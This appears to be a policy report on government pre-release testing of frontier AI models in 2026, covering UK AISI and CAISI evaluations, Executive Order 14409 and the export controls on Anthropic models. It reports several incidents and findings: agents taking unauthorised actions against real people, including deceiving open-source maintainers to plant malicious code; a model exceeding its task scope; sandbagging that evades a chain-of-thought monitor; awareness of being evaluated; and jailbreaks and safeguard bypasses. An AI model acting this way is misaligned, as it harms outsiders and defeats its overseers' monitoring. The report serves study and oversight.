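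Other estimates of the gap are not very different from CAISI's, although a Commerce Department body might be suspected of flattering American companies, particularly after Secretary Lutnick told it to study foreign systems for weaknesses. DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates of an American lead of about seven months. UK AISI, looking only at cyber capabilities, found that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI's figure is at the high end, but CAISI measured a broader set of abilities.

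CAISI also looks at things that have little to do with danger, such as censorship and popularity. When it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it found the model heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In the model's first month, users downloaded it only a tenth as often as DeepSeek's R1 over the same period. On cyber and software tasks, it did worse than older American models.

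The test of Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, was more urgent. Moonshot released the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, after which nobody would be able to withdraw it. On 23 July the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It was also weaker at turning known software flaws into working attacks. On 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the program, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average.

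Despite these averages, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed the range, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. The institutes had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' abilities, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. The test was partial because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark.

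The Kimi K3 report appeared on NIST's website a month after the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so the restriction either had exceptions or did not apply to joint work on a Chinese model. If CAISI may publish only on foreign models, the American public will learn more from it about models from DeepSeek and Moonshot than about those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

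### When a test reached real people

In a UK AISI test in July 2026, AI agents (models working through a long task on their own) took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one and ran its challenge 122 times, using seven models. The unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of those runs. The institute had given the models open internet access so that they could fetch tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

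The institute counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of the 43 runs in which the institute used it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

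The institute had left the test environment open to the internet, so the agents reached it without breaking out. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. The activity had already gone on for several days because nobody was monitoring the evaluation as it ran. On 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the institute's disclosure and one from another tester, a private company called Irregular. Irregular had meant to keep its evaluation off the internet but misconfigured it, according to OpenAI.

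In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. The institute also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Yet similar behaviour occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed. It is unclear whether the agents' reasoning treated the people they contacted as real. The one-in-five rate therefore reflects unusual conditions and should not be applied to ordinary use. The runs do show that such behaviour can happen without anyone asking for it.

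They also exposed a general problem with government testing. The testers had removed protections and made the tests more realistic to find out what a capable attacker could do, and each choice made an accident more likely. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and had not reviewed that decision quickly enough. It now requires a reason for granting such access and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. It planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On 1 October it reported on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

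Developers have also begun to take an interest in the testers' security. While preparing Astra, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing it and to give outside testers recommended security controls. This is reasonable, given what happened in July, but it will also give a company some influence over the conditions in which others examine its model.

### GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI used its experience to design a new test, a simulated cyber challenge that resembled the July runs. OpenAI gave the institute access to Astra before the model's release on 3 September 2026. The task was hard, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. This time, other language models wrote the replies to Astra's commands, so the commands never reached a real system or the internet.

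Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This difference supports the view that the missing instructions contributed to the July incident. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to produce such behaviour, Astra's written reasoning always addressed the scope of the task, but Astra still often exceeded it. It often sent the user requests for permission, and in some cases went ahead after receiving only an automatic reply.

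In one of OpenAI's own tests, the company gave the model a very hard problem and planted a vulnerable service nearby that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the service in 59.6% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. But UK AISI reported in a post on 28 September that, in its own test, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

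Both findings may be correct. The planted service and the simulated open-source project offer different opportunities to misbehave, and training that removes one kind of bad behaviour may leave another in place. Astra is also more capable, so it may find opportunities that Sol would miss. A government that had relied on the company's test would have had too favourable a picture. OpenAI included the institute's main findings in the document it published at release.

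The institute also studied how easily people could supervise the model. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. UK AISI therefore tested how well Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved 30.9-minute problems half the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed this only for 3.6-minute problems. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These abilities could help a model evade monitoring, but the institute did not test whether Astra does so.

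UK AISI could not complete its tests of how well people could monitor Astra during longer tasks, and the card attributes the limited depth of the analysis to limited testing time. The summaries of Astra's reasoning that UK AISI received through OpenAI's interface were also missing in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber runs. The institute intends to rely on such summaries to monitor its own evaluations, so it depends on the developer to provide them as well as access to the model.

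### Models that notice the test

In any simulated test, the model may behave differently if it detects the simulation. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake, the 12% figure is weak evidence of what it would do on real networks. UK AISI recognised this and began further experiments. It also noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting, so a model's statement that a target is fake is poor evidence that it would spare a real one.

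The opposite error, in which a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, would be harder to catch. Apollo Research, a private organisation, had three days to test Astra for deception. It found that the model mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Because of these mentions and the short access, Apollo declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour it observed as substantial evidence either way.

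A model might also hide what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment does not show that Astra would do this unprompted, but OpenAI admitted that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did. A government institute with less access would presumably do no better.

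Disguising the tests better may help only for a time. In April 2026 UK AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment to see what it could discover. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

For these reasons, a model's success on a capability test is more informative than its failure. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack, which proved that it was able to, unless it cheated. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because its token budget was too small, because the task was faulty or, in principle, because it chose to fail.

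### What changed after the tests

The best-documented effect of government testing is a repair to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites on a user's behalf. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were "useless" to an attacker because of the product's other protections. CAISI then combined them with a known technique for hijacking AI agents. In certain conditions, this combination could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. Burges Salmon reports that the attack worked about half the time and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

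This case is good evidence for outside testing, because OpenAI's own engineers had looked at the flaws and misjudged them. But other outside experts might have done the same work, and OpenAI already employed some. Before ChatGPT Agent's launch, 16 researchers with biosafety training had submitted 110 attempted attacks, and VentureBeat links pre-launch fixes to their findings. Government testers therefore deserve only part of the credit for the product's improved security.

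At Anthropic, the two institutes attacked several versions of the filters that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Their findings included "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat the safeguards for many different dangerous requests. Anthropic improved particular filters and also changed the underlying design. UK AISI began working on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI describes the work as ongoing. This may work better than a short test before each release, since attackers keep looking for new methods after a model comes out.

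CAISI (2025) confirmed that its work with UK AISI led both companies to make concrete improvements. All these accounts come from participants, who have an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. But the accounts agree with each other, and the one about ChatGPT Agent includes an admission that reflects poorly on OpenAI's engineers.

There is much less evidence that a test changed a release decision. Anthropic had already declared Mythos Preview too powerful for general release when UK AISI published its results. The American restrictions on Mythos and Fable later in 2026 come closest to an example, but Transformer judged that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on them. Private results may have delayed a launch or led a company to add protections before release, but outsiders cannot tell what most of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations found or what the developers did next.

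OpenAI had UK AISI's findings on Astra before the release. It acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor and promised not to let monitorability fall below a limit without new ways to show that a model is well behaved. It went ahead because its own evaluations had found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions, and it extended its monitoring to customers' use. These may have been good reasons, but OpenAI alone decided whether they were sufficient. Neither institute had the power to ask for another month of testing, and OpenAI published the findings on the day it began the release.

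## How did the US write its 2026 framework for early access to models?

UK AISI ran short of time with GPT-6 Astra and had no power to ask for more. Three months earlier, in June 2026, President Trump had signed an order to give American agencies regular access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted organisations get them. Developers do not have to take part. The policy began as a reaction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and officials finished the detailed text within four months of that model's announcement. The White House has refused to publish the text, so outsiders know it mainly from leaks and a lawsuit.

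### The alarm over Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would hold Mythos Preview back from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* explains the worry that such models can discover thousands of unknown flaws, faster than defenders can fix them. If defenders get the model first, they can fix some of these flaws before attackers start looking. The White House later based its policy on giving defenders the same head start.

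Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was so unusual. The law firm Faegre Drinker recorded the objection that other models could identify the same vulnerabilities. UK AISI's tests partly support both views, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's network range but GPT-5.5 soon followed. If several companies' models had these capabilities, though, the government had more reason to write a general rule instead of relying on one company's restraint.

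The Office of the National Cyber Director took the lead. In late April it held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to share the model with 70 more organisations, citing national security and questioning whether Anthropic had enough computing power for both its existing users and the government. The second reason suggests that agencies were already using the model or expected to. By June, 150 organisations had the preview, according to Breaking Defense, so Anthropic seems to have widened access eventually.

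This was a reversal for an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting requirement on its first day. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called it a "sharp change" from putting rapid innovation first to beat China. Officials discussed having the Pentagon test any model that federal, state or local governments would use. CAISI signed its new testing agreements in early May. Some officials publicly compared the system they had in mind to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before a company can sell it. On 11 May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump to commend the reported plan to screen models, arguing that Mythos had made voluntary, developer-led oversight inadequate.

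Mythos was very probably the main cause of the change. Officials named it in the April meetings, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's announcement had "set off alarm bells" in Washington. The order also deals almost entirely with cyber risk, the danger Mythos had highlighted, and does not provide for testing models on biological weapons or loss of control.

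### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

On 19 May the National Cyber Director's office briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on a draft order. The Information reported that intelligence and other agencies would review advanced models, and that companies could share them up to 90 days before public launch (cited in Srivastava, 2026, *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*).

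Reports differ on whether the draft was mandatory. Srivastava's article describes a voluntary framework under which developers "would be required to notify" the government before major releases. The website Tech Jacks Solutions calls the draft a mandatory review gate. But Lennett (2026) compared the draft with the signed order in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* and found that both ruled out a mandatory licence or permit. A comparison of the texts is better evidence than a summary, so the draft probably did not make review compulsory. It may still have required developers to notify the government of a coming model without requiring them to share it. Some of the confusion may also come from the Pentagon plan, which would have required testing.

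The length of the review was easier to negotiate. Some in the industry wanted 14 days instead of 90, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group. A company that waits 90 days can lose much of its lead. Kimi K3, for example, first completed UK AISI's network range about three months after Mythos Preview. But 14 days would leave testers little time to design a new test if the first results puzzled them.

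The White House invited AI executives to an Oval Office signing ceremony on 21 May, but Trump cancelled it hours beforehand. Lennett reports an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". BGR mentions only Sacks. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. These explanations are compatible, since a long review was the part of the draft most likely to slow American companies.

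The White House kept working on the policy after the ceremony was cancelled. A later list of government records includes a draft order dated 24 May, three days after the cancellation, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Trump signed the final version in private on 2 June. BGR found two notable changes from the draft. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce was formally included in the consultations, where the draft had provided for consulting the head of NIST directly.

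Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, argued that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document. The text did change little, as Cooksey says, but Sacks may be right about the effect. A developer can spend a month preparing its launch while the government has the model, but it would be harder to use three months that way.

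### What Section 3 provides

The order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department, to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for access. For a developer that takes part, the process has five steps:

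1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one above a threshold of cyber capability.
2. The NSA Director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon.
3. If the model is above the threshold, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the model during this time.
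4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely, at a time of its own choosing.

The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this correctly, but many reports, including O'Brien's for the Associated Press, treat the 30 days as a period before public release. The difference can be large. If the order had existed in April, the government's 30 days with Mythos Preview would have come before Anthropic gave the model to its first 50 partners. Anthropic did not release a public version, with additional guardrails, until June, Gizmodo reported. The order sets no length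 for the partners' early access and no minimum for the government's, so the government could get a model much more than a month before public release, or much less.

The order is less clear about who sets the threshold. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop the tests and determine the threshold. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA Director, which could mean setting the threshold or only deciding on a particular model. Critics often assume that the NSA does both. On either reading, the NSA helps set the threshold and then applies it, and the order provides no appeal.

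The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* noted that a capability threshold is a change from the computing thresholds the government used before. A capability threshold can cover a dangerous model even if it took little computing to train, but the government loses the early warning it would get from a report on a planned training run. A secret threshold also makes it harder for a company to tell whether its next model will need a review. That gives the company a reason to talk to the government early, but makes a launch harder to plan.

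The order forbids officials to read Section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence or permit for new models. This restriction applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls, and it did so against two Anthropic models within weeks. The order does not specify what should happen if the government finds a model dangerous during the 30 days. It also creates no right that a developer could enforce in court, so a company worried about leaks would need a separate agreement to hold the government to its promises of confidentiality.

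Section 2 adds practical help for organizations that a month of secret testing would do little to protect, such as a hospital running old software. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, where companies and infrastructure operators can pool reports of software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. It also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government therefore wants dangerous models to be used for defense as well as tested.

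The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that agencies would be collecting sensitive details of the most capable models, which makes their systems a target, and that the order relies on existing budgets, even though the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse.

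### The framework of 31 July

Officials worked out the details over the next two months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 29 July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed basic questions that were still open, including what counted as a frontier model and whether the process was truly voluntary. The finished document is seven pages long and dated 31 July, one day before the deadline.

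The government was already working with AI developers before the framework was complete. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model the same month. The records that Bot Mutiny describes include messages clearing trusted partners from 25 June onwards, five weeks before the framework was complete. The framework was therefore probably, in part, a written version of what officials and a few companies were already doing.

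On 4 August, officials went through the text with industry at a staff-level meeting in the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended. Forlini's sources also mention a variety of smaller companies, whereas a source for Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, said that only a handful of companies were at the briefing. Nolan reports that those present agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. The companies may have accepted the terms informally, which would fit a voluntary scheme.

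People briefed on the meetings described the framework's contents for Axios' *Scoop*. The framework defines a covered model as a closed model (one whose developer does not publish the weights) that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses risks to national security. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". On paper, this definition is looser than the order's cyber capability threshold and might let officials consider other dangers. But the order's tests concern only cyber capabilities, so it isn't clear how officials would establish those other dangers.

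During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a near-final model shows most accurately what customers will get, but by then the company has already set its launch plans, so a serious finding would be harder to act on.

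Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but did not say whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's staff. If so, the framework would restrict the use of unreleased models inside the company. Earlier proposals had mostly overlooked such internal use, which became an active concern after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But the order mentions protection against insider risk as a condition on the government's access, which suggests that the limits apply to government employees.

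### Open models and smaller companies

The framework excludes open models, and officials added a statement that nothing in it restricts such models after release. The exclusion is backwards in one respect, because a check before release would be worth more for an open model. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but nobody can recall published weights. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese models that worry Washington most, but this matters less because DeepSeek and Moonshot would be unlikely to give unreleased models to the NSA, and CAISI can test their weights after publication. The government mainly loses early access to any capable open model from an American company.

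It is unclear whether the exclusion helps or harms American developers of open models. They avoid a month of review, which may help them catch up with the leaders. But some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others did not know whether they could submit a model. Stan (2026) similarly argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favors large companies, because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not.

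The developers that helped draft the terms have an advantage, but it is easy to exaggerate. A small company whose models are far below the frontier loses little by not knowing the rules for frontier models. A company approaching the threshold is worse off, because it has to plan security measures and launch dates, and set investors' expectations, without seeing the terms its rivals helped draft. The choice of trusted partners also affects competition. A bank or security company that gets a covered model weeks before its competitors can repair its systems first, and may also build products on the model. The government has published no criteria for choosing these partners, and in August it was unclear whether even an allied government could be one.

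### How voluntary is it?

Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders dismissed the June order as "voluntary" and said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, referred to a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and later to a de facto licensing regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached much the same conclusion.

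Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, pointed out that a developer can decline to hand over a model but "can't decline the label". The NSA decides whether to apply the label, using a standard the company cannot see or contest. The label carries no legal penalty, but customers or investors may take it seriously if they hear that the NSA considers a model a powerful hacking tool.

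Refusing to take part may also be risky. Mondaq warns that it could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer deciding whether to submit its next model would have known about this and about the export controls in June. "Voluntary" accurately describes the order, but it probably understates the pressure on the largest developers. A company that the government has less reason to watch may feel much freer to refuse.

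### The refusal to publish

Trump's order requires secrecy for the cyber tests but not for the framework, which policymakers had expected to see. When Axios asked in August, a White House official said the administration was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

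Some parts of the process should be secret for good reasons. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks the agency considers hard. A list of trusted partners would show attackers which companies had a powerful model, and might reveal a developer's customers. These reasons don't explain why the public isn't allowed to read the rules on how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how a company applies to be a partner. The companies' staff have seen those rules, and Axios had much of the content within about a day of the meeting.

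In September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology made this distinction in a letter to Trump. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions of the framework for security but asked for the standards, structure and operating details. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework while it was writing its own rules. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, groups that rarely agree on regulation. A month earlier, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four colleagues had objected to opaque standards and unpredictable oversight (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A U.S. Senate letter (2026) from August also called for a public framework in statute.

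Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, requested the complete framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August (Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026)) and sued four federal bodies for it on 1 September. Its explanation of the suit, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, supports rigorous testing but argues that this administration has used regulation to reward some companies and punish others. Two weeks later, the group narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement.

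On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release anything. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and claimed that every page was exempt. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The index to the records still tells outsiders something:

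| Records | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, 7 pages | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government deliberations or advice |
| A draft of the executive order, 7 pages | 24 May | Privileged government deliberations or advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

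The government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers propose customers and the government approves or rejects them. That process would fit both the order's language about choosing partners together and Constantin's report of officials dictating access.

The exemption claimed for national security applies only to information that the government has properly classified, but the White House official implied to Axios in August that the framework was unclassified. Agencies may have classified it since, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The privilege for deliberations normally protects advice given before a decision, so it also seems a poor fit for a finished text that officials had already shown to companies. A court might still accept one of the other grounds. As of 6 November, Bot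 Mutiny had found no ruling on any of them in the documents it reviewed.

The terms on which the government examines companies' models are not public, but the administration has disclosed more about a separate accord that six companies signed in September on their internal controls. After a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and aim to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

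### GPT-6 Astra

At least one major model appears to have gone through the process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Astra's performance in cyber tests probably put it above the threshold, but Altman's statement does not establish whether the NSA designated it, how long the government had it, or whether officials asked for changes. Neither side is required to disclose the results.

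The withheld messages concern early access to "a covered model" and continue until 17 September, two weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Either officials were still clearing partners for Astra, perhaps for a less restricted version, or they had moved on to another model. The names that would show which is true are in the 46 pages that the government will not release.

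## What happens when a government wants a release stopped or limited?

Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which included a voluntary scheme for early access, the Commerce Department used a different law to require a licence for two models that Anthropic had already released. Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Both sets of limits ended within three weeks. No court ruled on the main legal question, which was whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

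### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

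The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience, as News Times (2026) reported from Bloomberg's copy of the letter. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

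The company seems to have had a few hours' warning at most. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted it that same Friday. The letter did not describe the danger in any detail, and Anthropic wrote that officials had so far given it only verbal evidence.

The government reportedly issued the order because researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers, from Glasswing partner Amazon, had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, would neither confirm nor deny this to a House committee in July. He insisted that the order was based on "our evaluation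 of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but denied that it mattered. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the technique gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic's account had changed a little. Its first statement mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and the later post also mentioned exploit code. Summarising press reports, the law firm Mayer Brown describes a more serious bypass in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one that opened up the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities. Amazon's report does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate.

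In the letter itself, Lutnick cited a different reason, a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. The two reasons are compatible, since a bypass is more alarming if a hostile intelligence service might use it, but Lutnick did not explain the connection.

On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, and the talks continued almost daily. Meanwhile the company trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

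Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. For a few days, the government allowed Mythos 5 while still blocking Fable 5, the safer version with more safeguards. This makes some sense if officials were worried about diversion, because they knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the requirements again, as the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported.

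The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic publicly committed to giving the government expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic was already doing some of this work. But it promised early access while negotiating the return of its main product, within a month of an executive order that had asked for such access on a voluntary basis.

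### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). These talks began before Anthropic switched off its models, so fear of a similar order cannot have prompted them.

The limits came late. On Wednesday 24 June Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. By the next day it was public that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict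 a model before its launch. (In April the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to share Mythos Preview more widely, but some organisations already had that model.)

The preview opened with about 20 companies on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. Altman called the request "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, because the company had been planning an open launch. He told his staff that officials were approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI also described a process in which it proposed names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Its published wording was milder, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared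 with the government", which might suggest that officials only received a list.

A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Nobody had reported a specific failure in those safeguards. OpenAI, however, considered Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit but had not produced a working one.

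CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model on 9 July. The White House objected to the phrase "green light". An official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

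### What the two companies went through

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| State of the model | Already released | Not yet released |
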